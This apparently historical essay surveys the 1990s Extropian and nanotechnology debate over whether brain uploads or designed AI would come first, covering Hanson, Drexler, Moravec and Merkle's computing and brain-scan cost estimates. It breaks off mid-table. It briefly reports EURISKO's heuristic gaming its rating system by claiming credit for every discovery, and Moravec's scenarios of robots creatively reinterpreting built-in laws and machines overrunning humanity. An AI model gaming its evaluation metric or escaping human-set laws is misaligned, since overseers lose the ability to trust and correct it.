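# Uploads or designed AI first: the 1990s debate among Extropians and nanotechnology enthusiasts

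## The question, and the people who argued over it

From the late 1980s through the 1990s, a small circle of technologists, many of them in California, argued over whether uploads or designed AI would arrive first. An upload is a working computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning that brain. Designed AI is machine intelligence at or above the human level that is not a copy of anyone's brain. At the time, this usually meant software that engineers would write by hand or evolve by trial and selection. The debate took place in a magazine, a newsletter, a newsgroup and an email list. The participants cared which came first because they expected either kind of mind to surpass ordinary humans soon after it appeared, and so to have a large influence on what followed.

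### Copying a mind and designing one

Robin Hanson, who worked at NASA in the early 1990s and later became an economist, explained the difference most plainly in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He described making an upload in two stages. Researchers would first model how the internal state of each kind of small brain piece changes as its neighbours act on it. A piece might be a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), a whole cell or a cluster of cells. They would then take one real brain apart, record every piece, its state and its connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models of the pieces are good enough, the computer should respond to an input with the same sort of output as the original brain, even if it misses some detail.

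Uploading doesn't require anyone to know why the brain is intelligent. Hanson compared it to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it was written in. For the brain, the language is the behaviour of synapses and cells, and the program is everything the person knows and wants. Designing AI is closer to writing a new program, which requires either a theory of what makes a mind work or a search process that will find one.

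The comparison makes uploading sound a little easier than it is, because someone who ports software usually has a manual for the old language, and nobody had one for neurons. Hanson allowed for this by predicting "proto-uploads", models that get some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He thought most of them would go mad or try to kill themselves.

He also set aside the question of whether an upload would feel anything. It would act as if it did, since it would act like the original brain, and many people would believe it. Setting the question aside seems fair in an argument about which technology would arrive first, because a model that can do a person's job changes the economy whether or not it feels anything.

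A third possibility was intelligence amplification (IA), which meant making existing human minds smarter. Hanson's essay doesn't use the term, but it describes "cyborg" humans who keep their biological brains and wrap them in computer agents, visual pre-processors and private banks of information. Others had more modest means in mind, such as nutrients, drugs and mental techniques. Some members of the email list counted uploading as a kind of IA because it starts from a person, but others did not. So a 1990s prediction that IA will beat AI may or may not be about uploads.

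### What nanotechnology would supply

Most people in the debate expected help from molecular nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposed technology of machines that build and inspect objects molecule by molecule. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of a popular book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, asks the reader to picture an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, then to shrink it a million times and run it a million times faster, with molecules as the workpieces. Such a factory could make almost anything, including more machinery. It did not exist, and the chapter is candid that nanotechnology had arrived as an idea and a research direction only. (The word has since drifted. Much of what now goes by the name of nanotechnology is small-scale chemistry and materials science, with no molecular factories in it.)

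Nanotechnology mattered to the uploading question because enthusiasts expected it to produce instruments fine enough to scan a brain and computers fast enough to emulate one.

*Looking Forward* says little about brains, but enthusiasts soon proposed tools for uploading them. The web page *Uploading by the Nanoreplacement Procedure* describes a scheme in which doctors inject billions of microscopic machines into the brain. Each machine settles beside a neuron and monitors its inputs and outputs until it can predict them perfectly, then kills the neuron and takes over its function. The page also points out that a neuron may receive signals from millimetres away and send them as far as a metre, so it is hard to see how a machine smaller than a cell could monitor them all.

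The hopes for computers rested on firmer arithmetic. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted to know how much computing a brain does, and one of his methods was to look at its energy bill. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from a brain that uses about 25 watts and allowed 10 of those for useful computation. A nerve impulse in an insulated fibre jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges and recharges a stretch of membrane, at a cost of roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Dividing the power by the cost of a jump gives a ceiling:

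10 watts ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

Merkle estimated that a signal meets about one synapse per millimetre, so a jump counts as roughly one synapse operation. He then checked the figure against two others. Counting synapses (about 10¹⁵, each firing about ten times a second) gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. Scaling up from the retina, which physiologists understood fairly well, gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁴. These operations are larger, though, and closer to additions than to single synaptic events. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

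He compared this with a desktop computer built with mature nanotechnology, which he estimated would perform at least 10²⁵ gate operations per second. His most startling claim, that one such machine could match a billion to a trillion people, comes from this ratio. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since a logic gate does less in one step than a synapse does. But the margin is at least a billion, so even if it were reduced by a factor of a thousand, the desktop computer could still easily run a brain.

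But Merkle added the condition that somebody would have to write the software. Cheap, fast computers help uploading and designed AI about equally. Uploading also needs the brain-reading instruments, while designed AI can do without them but needs the software that Merkle was still waiting for.

### The people

Drexler and Peterson, who were married at the time, set up the nonprofit Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986, the year Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* brought nanotechnology to a general audience. The historian W. Patrick McCray writes in *California Dreamin'* that they first recruited people they already knew from the campaign for human settlements in space, and that Silicon Valley programmers followed, some of them from Xanadu, an early attempt at a worldwide hypertext system. By his account, money came from John Walker, whose company Autodesk made design software, from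 Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the software firm Lotus, and from ordinary engineers who had profited from a stock offering and sent a few thousand dollars.

Cryonicists also joined the debate. They arranged to have their bodies or brains frozen at death, in the hope that later medicine could revive them, and Drexler had suggested that molecular machines might repair the damage. They therefore had a practical interest in a technology that could inspect a brain molecule by molecule.

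The Foresight Institute was a fringe body with respectable supporters. Its *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) lists among the institute's advisers Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, and Stewart Brand, who had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*. The same issue carries an article by Merkle on how many bytes human memory holds, so people in this circle were measuring brains in computer units from early on. The institute held its first conference in October 1989, with 150 invited guests from organizations such as IBM, Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo, according to its *1989: The Conference That Started a Field*.

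Anyone who could not get an invitation could read sci.nanotech, a group on Usenet, the network of public discussion boards that predated the web. Its official description, in a list of newsgroups on a CERN server, was "Self-reproducing molecular-scale machines." J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers who signed himself JoSH, moderated the group and approved each message. He reprinted Foresight's newsletter there and copied good material from elsewhere. For example, he copied the June 1989 post *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (Merkle 1989) from a cryonics mailing list.

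The Extropians had broader interests and were much louder. Their founder, Max More, was born Max O'Connor in Bristol, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles to write a philosophy doctorate on personal identity. In 1988 he and Tom Bell, who also wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. They used the word to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth, as the opposite of entropy. Diane Duane had already used it in a 1983 *Star Trek* novel, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*. An Extropy Institute followed, and an email list started in 1991. The institute's prospectus (More 1997, *Extropy Institute information*) lists aims that include using technology to extend life, augment intelligence, leave the planet and develop artificial intelligence. The Extropians' politics were libertarian, and few of them would probably have supported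 a proposal that a central authority hold back one technology until another was ready.

They were also few. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the list. He listened to a man in Los Angeles explain which bodies he wanted after uploading himself, and was tempted to dismiss the whole group as fans who had mistaken science fiction for fact. He held back partly because he had heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discuss the same ideas.

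The three communities shared many of their most active people. Merkle wrote for Foresight's newsletter, posted to the newsgroup sci.nanotech and published an article called "Uploading Consciousness" in *Extropy*. Reboil's *Extropy*, an entry in a small wiki, also lists six articles by Hall and two by Hans Moravec among the magazine's contents. Moravec was a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and the magazine had reviewed his 1988 book *Mind Children* in its second issue. Drexler contributed to a set of forecasts in *Extropy*. Minsky, the Foresight adviser, gave the keynote at the Extropians' 1995 conference. *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson 1992) was posted to sci.nanotech in May 1992 and later appeared in *Extropy* with the spelling of its title corrected.

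Because of this overlap, their agreements may deserve less weight. A nanotechnology newsletter, a newsgroup and a transhumanist magazine all treat the brain as a machine of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but they may be closer to one source than three, since Merkle's article thanks both Drexler and Moravec for their comments.

### What survives of the argument

The record has a large gap, because the Extropians list was private from 1991 until the summer of 1996 and a public archive began only that July. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, confirmed that one reason for the privacy was to let members speak their minds without word getting back to their employers. When a member asked about the earlier messages, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, replied that no archive of the first five years existed. He suggested that people repost their own best work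 and quote others only with consent.

Three years later the gap distressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen and one of the list's most insistent voices on AI. He compared it, largely in capital letters, to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, because More had practically all of the missing messages himself and believed at least two others did too. This is consistent with his 1996 statement if he meant that there was no archive for members to consult. The early messages have stayed out of public view, apart from fragments that reached other lists. One of these, a table of statistics in Wilson (1994), *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, shows 24 messages from 21 people in a period around the end of May 1994. The list was evidently less active than usual then, because the man who forwarded the table joked about how quiet it had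 become.

The list from mid-1996 into the early 2000s is open to anyone and runs to more than a hundred thousand messages. In *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, Deku-shrub (2017) pieced together most of the magazine's 17 issues, and a reader replied that he had scanned all the missing ones except the second. Many sci.nanotech posts also survive in old Usenet collections.

Finished essays survive from the first half of the 1990s, but very little of the discussion around them does. Hanson's essay on uploads came out in 1994, in the middle of this gap, and the list's response to it that year is not on public record. The record from the late 1990s has more quick replies than finished essays, and many of those replies were written late at night. The debate may seem to grow more heated as the decade goes on. Some of that change is surely real, but some of it comes from which files people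 kept.

### Three questions under one heading

People used the question "Which comes first?" to argue about three things, and they often moved from one to another within a single message.

One question is whether uploading a mind or designing an AI is technically easier. Both need powerful computers, so the answer depends mainly on whether it is harder to read a brain and model its cells or to work out how to build a mind without a brain to copy. Relevant evidence includes the resolution of microscopes, the price of computing, and the state of AI research in a given year.

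Another question is which path gives better values. An upload would start with the values of the person scanned, good or bad, while a designed AI would start with whatever values its makers managed to put into it, which might be less than they intended. The comparison depends on how much one trusts people with sudden power and how much one trusts engineers to specify what they want. It also depends on whether either kind of mind would keep its original values after years of being copied, sped up and edited. The 1999 exchange on the list was mostly about this.

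The two paths might also differ in how quickly further change would follow. Owners of an upload could copy it and run it faster as soon as they had the hardware, but a mind that nobody understands may be hard to improve. The builders of a designed AI would presumably know more about how it worked, and so might the AI itself. It was unclear whether that knowledge would lead to rapid self-improvement, and whether rapid change was desirable, though many Extropians were impatient for it.

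Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who thought uploading was much the harder project could still want uploads first, and would then have a reason to speed up work on brain scanning. Someone else could expect designed AI to arrive first and bring faster change, and favour it for both reasons. Each technology could also help produce the other, which complicates all three questions. Uploaded engineers running at many times human speed could work on designed AI, and a capable designed AI could work on brain scanners, so the second technology might arrive years after the first or only weeks after.

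## Drexler and Moravec on copying brains and building minds, 1986 to 1998

Drexler's view of whether uploads or designed AI would come first depends on what one counts as AI. In the chapter on thinking machines in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler 1986), he distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people. He expected technical AI to lead to automated engineering and scientific research, and social AI to lead toward machines that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. One system might have both abilities. Drexler thought technical AI would matter more and might be easier to build, because a machine that passes for human has to mimic what humans know and how they think, as well as be intelligent.

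His best evidence that automated engineering was coming was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and some of these proposed new heuristics and rated the old ones. Lenat gave it two hundred pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game and a program that simulated battles, and let it design fleets overnight. In the morning he weeded out the bad designs. The resulting fleet won the 1981 national tournament, and a very different one won in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the result. The rating system could also go wrong. One heuristic reached the highest possible value by listing itself as a contributor to every valuable discovery, and Lenat had to add rules to remove heuristics of this kind.

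Drexler was more cautious about programming a general intelligence. He wrote that it would take new science, so it couldn't be projected firmly. He was more confident about assemblers, his name for nanotechnology's building machines, because he thought they needed only engineering. He therefore looked for a route to AI that didn't depend on anyone working out how to program it, and found one based on the brain.

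Drexler described virus-sized machines that would examine a brain one cell at a time, and one molecule at a time where necessary. Engineers would learn how neurons behave, build devices that respond in the same way, and connect them in the same pattern as the brain's neurons. Like Hanson after him, Drexler stressed that nobody would need to understand the result. He compared the process to a photocopier, which copies a page without reading it, and said the approach "seems guaranteed to work".

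Drexler's guarantee depends on a large condition that he stated himself, that the engineers get all the parts right, including the way they fit together. The photocopier comparison makes this look easier than it is, because a smudged photocopy can still be read, but a copied brain has to run, and small errors can build up as it does. Drexler also didn't estimate how long it would take to examine a brain, a calculation that Merkle took on three years later.

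Drexler called the result AI and didn't discuss whether it would be a particular person, so it could be an upload or something nearer to designed AI, depending on how closely the engineers followed one person's brain. He was interested in how much engineering it could do, while others around him were thinking about their own futures. In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, a talk that Drexler introduced, Minsky (1995) looked forward to doctors routinely running nanoprobes into a brain, reading out its knowledge and loading it into a roomier, more reliable one. Until then he saw little to do except get frozen, and he left the subject there for fear of scaring away any research sponsors in the audience.

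### A year's work in ten seconds

Drexler estimated the speed of a brain-like machine by comparing its parts with the brain's. A synapse responds in thousandths of a second, and the experimental electronic switches of the day responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The smaller improvement sets the limit, so a device with the brain's structure and electronic parts should run about a million times faster than a brain.

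Synapses also change with use, which is how a brain learns. Drexler's design therefore included a tiny mechanical computer and some assemblers beside each switch, to rebuild the switch in response to activity. He thought the device would still fit in less than a cubic centimetre. Shorter wires mean shorter delays, which raised his estimate of the device's speed to more than ten million times that of a brain.

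Heat was the obstacle, so for a conservative design Drexler went back to a speedup of a million and imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with cooling water forced through it at high pressure. It would draw 15 megawatts and heat three tons of water a minute to boiling point. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as a human engineer does in a year. Ten seconds at a million times normal speed is ten million seconds of thought, or about 2,800 hours, which is roughly a year of eight-hour days, including weekends.

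Engineers also spend a lot of time waiting for tests, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. Drexler answered that designers who work with exact molecular parts can calculate more and test less, and that assemblers could build apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. His forecast therefore depends on assemblers both to build the machine and to run its experiments quickly.

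Drexler fairly clearly expected designed AI of the technical sort to come first and to help make brain copying possible. Computer-aided design would keep improving, and successors to EURISKO would take over more of the engineer's work until automated systems pulled ahead on their own. These systems would help people develop molecular technology. Assemblers would then make it possible to build AI that thinks a million times faster than a brain, whether its design came from a brain or from programs that evolved to run on brain-like hardware. Drexler never ranked a copied brain against a designed mind with the full range of human abilities, the comparison that most interested people on the Extropians list.

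Drexler also did not treat either copying brains or building minds as safer than the other. He warned that advanced AI could "maneuver people out of existence", but he linked the danger to who controlled the systems and how well people had prepared. Twenty years later, in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that computer power had grown 10,000-fold but that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. That fits his earlier caution about programming a mind.

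### The robot surgeon

The upload scenario that people remember comes from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Moravec (1989) retold it more briefly in *After Life*. The patient is awake, and Moravec addresses the patient as "you".

A robot surgeon opens the numbed skull and lays a hand on the surface of the brain. Microscopic instruments cover the hand, and a cable connects it to a computer beside the patient. The hand scans the first few millimetres of tissue, using magnetic resonance to make a three-dimensional chemical map and arrays of antennas to pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of human brain structure to write a program that models this layer. The program runs in a small part of the computer and receives copies of the signals that reach the living tissue. A screen highlights any difference between the program's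 output and the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two match almost perfectly.

The patient then tests the simulation by holding down a button, which makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the simulation's output to the rest of the brain. The patient should notice no change when pressing the button, releasing it and pressing it again. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still receives signals, but its output no longer has any effect, so the surgeon cuts it away and removes it by suction. The surgeon's hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer.

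By the end the skull is empty, though the patient has been conscious throughout. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient's eyes open in a new body, in the style and colour they chose. They can turn up a speed control to think a thousand times faster, or store copies of themselves in case of accidents.

The slow pace addresses a worry about identity. If a machine destroyed the whole brain and then started a copy, the patient might well wonder who would wake up. In the gradual procedure, no single step looks like the one at which the person dies. The button is less convincing as a check on accuracy, because a patient can report only what the rest of the brain picks up in those few seconds. A fault in tissue that happened to be idle would go unnoticed.

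The surgeon is the most important detail for whether uploads or AI come first, because a robot that can write a working model of living brain tissue during an operation is already a very capable AI. The bedside computer is also powerful enough to run a person. Moravec's first upload therefore wakes up in a world that has had advanced robots for some time. Moravec had suggested this before the scene, when he wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it staring stupidly at ultra-intelligent machines that described their discoveries in baby talk. He offered uploading as a way for people to catch up.

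### From the retina to the whole brain

Merkle had used the retina to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, but Moravec based his whole estimate on it, because it was neural tissue whose function he knew how to program. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye. Each carries a signal about ten times a second on a feature, such as an edge or a movement, in its own patch of the image. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to compute one such signal.

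1,000,000 fibres × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

That was about the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the late 1980s. To scale up from the retina to the whole brain, Moravec could multiply by the ratio of their neuron counts, about 1,000, or of their volumes, about 100,000. He chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10¹³ instructions per second. This is the weakest step in the calculation, since the two ratios differ by a factor of a hundred and he gave no particular reason for choosing a value midway between them.

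He took his dates from the price of computing, which had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty, or around 2030. (Strictly, the supercomputer's gap of 10,000 would take nearer twenty-seven years to close.)

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) changed the multiplier, scaling up by volume alone, and arrived at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This was ten times his earlier estimate, but the predicted date hardly changed because computers were improving faster. Their capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He now expected home computers to have the necessary power before 2030.

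These were the later entries in a long series, which Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out with some candour:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Basis | Hardware and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | A million linked chips by about 1984, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | The same | A supercomputer by about 2000, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
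| 1988–89 | 10¹³ | Retina × 10,000 | A supercomputer around 2010, a personal computer around 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina × 100,000 | A home computer before 2030 |

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold in 24 years, and his predicted date moved back by decades. Much of that delay arose because the early dates assumed crash programmes that nobody funded. From the late 1980s onward, his date for personal computers held steady.

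Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He calculated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated moves at a rate equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The comparison supports that estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called this plausible, but nobody had measured it.

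Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was for efficient programs that do the same job as assemblies of a thousand neurons without reproducing the cells, so it can't be used to date the first computer able to run an upload. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. An upload copies the cells, so by his reasoning it would need more powerful hardware than an equally intelligent robot, and that hardware would take longer to arrive.

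The paper appeared in the first issue of a new transhumanist journal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted its abstract to the Extropians list in March 1998. In the published exchange that followed, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical brain tissue. He also thought the estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, based on neuron counts. But by his own numbers, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which should have made the estimate too high.

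Sandberg's other calculation was sounder. He took about 10⁸ columns of cells in the cortex, linked each to one percent of the others, and allowed 100 signals per second along each link. That gives 10¹⁶ events per second, the same figure Merkle had reached by counting synapses and a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because two small neurons could evolve as easily as one twice the size. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because if computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold increase takes about seven years.

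Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware came from chess, image analysis and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to be short of computing power. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster chips don't supply. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few people suddenly received enormous computers, but he held that under existing conditions computing power set the pace. Hanson, who had argued four years earlier that uploads might come first, said Moravec's article had made him "seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales".

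### Why Moravec bet on robots

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared three ways of building a mind. He described directly imitating nervous systems as very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious. Conventional AI had imitated some rational thought, but he put that at about a millionth of the problem. He expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from his own field, robotics, in which researchers built machines that had to see and move in the physical world.

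Moravec held this view steadily. In 1989 he accepted that both neural imitation and conventional AI could solve the whole problem given enough time, but he already favoured robotics. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) repeated the 1993 ranking almost word for word, as did an essay the following year. The repetition suggests that he meant it but adds no new argument.

The argument begins with the surprising finding that computers were better at reasoning than at seeing and moving. Early programs that proved theorems did about as well as college freshmen, but when researchers attached cameras and arms to their computers, the machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec's explanation was that animals had been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Humans find reasoning hard because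 they are bad at it, and they don't notice how good they are at seeing.

If that is right, a builder should start with the old skills and add the recent ones last, as evolution did. Evolution also shows that such a path exists and consists of small steps, each useful in itself. Moravec hoped that each step would find customers too, so that sales of simple robots would pay for research on better ones. He planned four generations:

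- From 2000 to 2010, robots with the brainpower of a reptile would find their way around buildings and handle everyday objects. Most of them would have "the personality of a washing machine".
- From 2010 to 2020, robots would learn from success and failure, roughly as a mammal does.
- From 2020 to 2030, robots would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them in the real one.
- From 2030 to 2040, robots would reason as well as humans, with software from the conventional AI industry joined to the skills they already had.

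In this forecast, Moravec describes people turning themselves into machines only in his account of the world around 2050. His timetable therefore puts designed AI a decade or more before uploads.

Moravec was a roboticist predicting that robotics would win, which is some reason to doubt him. His case against copying brains was also weaker than his case for robots. It rested mainly on how tedious it would be to examine a brain, and he added that new instruments might change that. The nanotechnologists were promising such instruments, so someone who believed Drexler about assemblers could accept nearly everything Moravec wrote about robots and still expect uploads first.

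### Descendants either way

Moravec could be relaxed about whether uploads or designed AI came first because he regarded robots as humanity's offspring. *Mind Children* is named for them, and in *After Life* he called them humanity's "artificial progeny". In 1993 he wrote that when machines overtook people, one could regard them as a worthy successor to humanity or as humanity transformed, depending on one's point of view.

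Moravec also expected the two kinds of mind to become alike. In his forecasts, robot-run companies move into space to escape taxes, and people who want to become machines have to leave Earth. He called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans. They continually redesign themselves and trade improvements until their origins are hard to tell. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) describes an uploaded human at a disadvantage in this world. A human mind needs the illusion of a body and a physical setting to stay sane, and maintaining the illusion takes computing time. Moravec compared the upload among artificial minds to a deep-sea diver plodding through a troupe of acrobatic dolphins. To support itself, it pares down the illusion, then replaces its inner workings with programs bought from the AIs. Eventually, Moravec wrote, "it will have become an AI". If he was right, the kind of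 mind that comes first will have only a temporary lead.

On Earth, Moravec trusted uploads less than robots. Engineers could build laws into a robot, but a human who became an expandable machine would have none built in and might "routinely trample the planet". He therefore proposed that anyone who wanted the conversion should give up their legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave Earth. His view runs against the hope that uploads would be safer because they start with human values.

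This argument relies heavily on calling robots "children", and the comparison may be too weak to support it. Human children share their parents' genes and grow up among people, so parents have some reason to expect them to care about similar things. A robot has no human genes and no childhood. It could descend from human engineering and still want nothing that any human would recognise as worthwhile.

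Moravec's answer for the first few decades was a law requiring every robot company to have at its core something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, perhaps the whole body of corporate law, so that the company would have no desire to cheat. He expected some creative interpretations, of which EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic was an earlier, small-scale example, and a period of tuning. He also admitted that accident or malice could produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. He expected law-abiding companies to combine to suppress it, and limits on company size to keep any one of them from growing too strong.

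Moravec expected the built-in laws to lose their importance in space, as the ex-companies rewrote themselves with no human voters to direct them. He relied instead on habit and reputation. He thought ex-humans would probably stay decent ("why choose to become a psychopath?") and that in a society of immortals the trustworthy would get the best deals. But a reputation for fair dealing protects those who have something to trade, and it is hard to see what ordinary humans would have to offer.

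Moravec didn't claim that people on Earth would stay protected. In his long-range forecast, a wave of computing machinery spreads out from the Exes and converts everything in its path, and the robots that guard Earth cannot stop it. People may live on as simulations in the memories of much larger minds, whose concerns are as far beyond human concerns as ours are beyond those of bacteria. He wrote about this with more wonder than alarm. Creating uploads before designed AI would not have prevented it, since he expected any upload that kept up with its neighbours to become one of those minds.

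## Merkle's 1989 calculation of what a brain scan would take

Moravec thought copying a brain would be slow, partly because examining one in detail is tedious. In a technical report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle (1989) had already calculated how many slices, microscopes, electrons and computer chips it would take to trace every connection in a human brain. He concluded that a project costing about a billion dollars could do it within ten to twenty years, using improved versions of equipment that laboratories already owned.

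Merkle hoped that brain maps would help doctors understand diseases such as epilepsy and Alzheimer's, and that they would help AI research. He didn't mention uploading in the report. AI researchers seemed to him no closer to giving machines common sense after decades of work. He expected them to succeed eventually, because brains prove that intelligence is possible, but he couldn't say when. If evolution took 100 million years, he wrote, engineers who worked a hundred thousand times faster would still need a thousand years. He thought analysing a natural brain might well be quicker than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch.

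The thousand years is hardly a forecast, since engineers don't search blindly as evolution does. The argument may also favor designed AI over uploading, because brain mapping could lead to designed AI first. Merkle expected knowledge of brain circuits to influence AI, as knowledge of the retina had already influenced machine vision. An engineer who learns from a partial map how one region works can use the idea at once, while an upload needs the whole map.

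A year earlier, Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) described work by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had analysed experiments in which people studied text, pictures or music and later took sensitive tests of what they remembered. People retained about two bits per second whatever the material, which comes to roughly 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes, over a lifetime. The figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, but it was small enough for Merkle to suggest that existing hardware was nearly sufficient for a humanlike machine, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware", and a brain scan was one way to learn this.

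### From one brain to a thousand microscopes

The calculation starts with the smallest thing the scan must show. The finest nerve fibres are about 0.1 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). If a stain darkens the cell membrane, a fibre cut across looks like a small ring, and Merkle judged that a ring is readable when its line is a tenth as thick as the ring is wide. That sets the resolution at 0.01 microns, or 100 angstroms. He then divided the brain into cubes of that size, called voxels. A cubic centimetre contains 10³ cubic millimetres, each of those contains 10⁹ cubic microns, and each cubic micron contains 10⁶ voxels:

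1,350 cubic centimetres × 10³ × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ voxels

Most of the later figures scale with this one, so they depend heavily on the choice of resolution. Halving the width of each voxel would multiply the number of voxels by eight. Merkle thought a coarser scan might well be good enough.

Microscopists usually cut nervous tissue into slices 0.1 microns thick or less, which tend to buckle and tear. Merkle chose slices one micron thick. The brain is about 7 centimetres high, so it would yield about 70,000 of them, each 14 by 18 centimetres. The largest such slices anyone had made measured 12 by 16 millimetres, less than a tenth as long and as wide. He thought this was because nobody had wanted bigger ones. He sketched a cutting machine based on the meat slicer in a delicatessen, where a flat plate supports the soft block as it slides into the blade.

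A one-micron slice is 100 voxels thick, so an ordinary electron micrograph would show all 100 layers on top of one another. Merkle proposed using tomography, the method used in hospital CAT scanners, in which a computer combines views from many angles to work out what is inside. Experiments suggested that each slice would need about 300 views.

He next worked out how many electrons the microscopes would have to send through the tissue. A microscope judges how dense a spot is by counting the electrons that get through, and chance makes the count vary. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the count, so measuring density to one part in 128 takes 128², or about 16,000, electrons. Tomography triples that to 48,000 per voxel:

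1.3 × 10²¹ voxels × 4.8 × 10⁴ electrons ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ electrons

This is about ten million coulombs of charge. Spread over three years, that is a current of a tenth of an ampere, or a tenth of a milliampere for each of 1,000 microscopes sharing the work. Microscopes already on the market could supply that. At half a million dollars each, the 1,000 microscopes would cost $500 million, half the intended budget. Merkle admitted that the three years and the 1,000 microscopes were arbitrary.

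The required speed was harder to achieve. Each microscope would have 2.4 milliseconds to photograph each patch of tissue a tenth of a millimetre square, which is too short for a mechanical stage to stop and start. Merkle proposed mounting the slices on a spinning disc, so that the microscope would follow a spiral like the needle on a record. Magnetic coils would move the beam with the tissue to keep the image still. Nobody had built such a microscope, although television sets of the time swept their beams much faster.

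### The computing bill

Storing the complete image would take about 10²² bits, which Merkle considered out of reach for the next twenty years. He therefore wanted computers to analyse the pictures as they arrived and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, recording its type, branches and synapses. At 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, these records would fit into 10¹⁷ bits, and optical tape for that much data already cost less than $100 million.

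Reconstructing the inside of the slices would take about 1,000 operations per voxel. Merkle couldn't calculate the cost of recognising neurons in the result, because nobody knew what the program would have to do. He allowed 10,000 operations per voxel for everything, based on existing work and on estimates of how much computing human vision does:

1.3 × 10²¹ voxels × 10⁴ operations = 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

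The most powerful computer then proposed, IBM's TF-1, would have done less than a hundred-thousandth of this work in three years. Merkle instead based his cost estimate on a specialised $406 chip that performed 320 million operations per second. The job would have needed over 400 million of these chips, at a total cost of $340 billion including circuit boards and other parts. But the price of computing was falling a hundredfold or more every decade, so he expected the same work to cost $3.4 billion in ten years and $34 million in twenty.

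| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and handling slices | 70,000 at up to $100 | $7 million |
| Electron microscopes | 1,000 at $500,000 | $500 million |
| Chips that turn the signal into numbers | 270,000 at $200 | $54 million |
| Camera chips | 81,000 at $100 | $8 million |
| Tape and tape drives | 10¹⁷ bits | $110–200 million |
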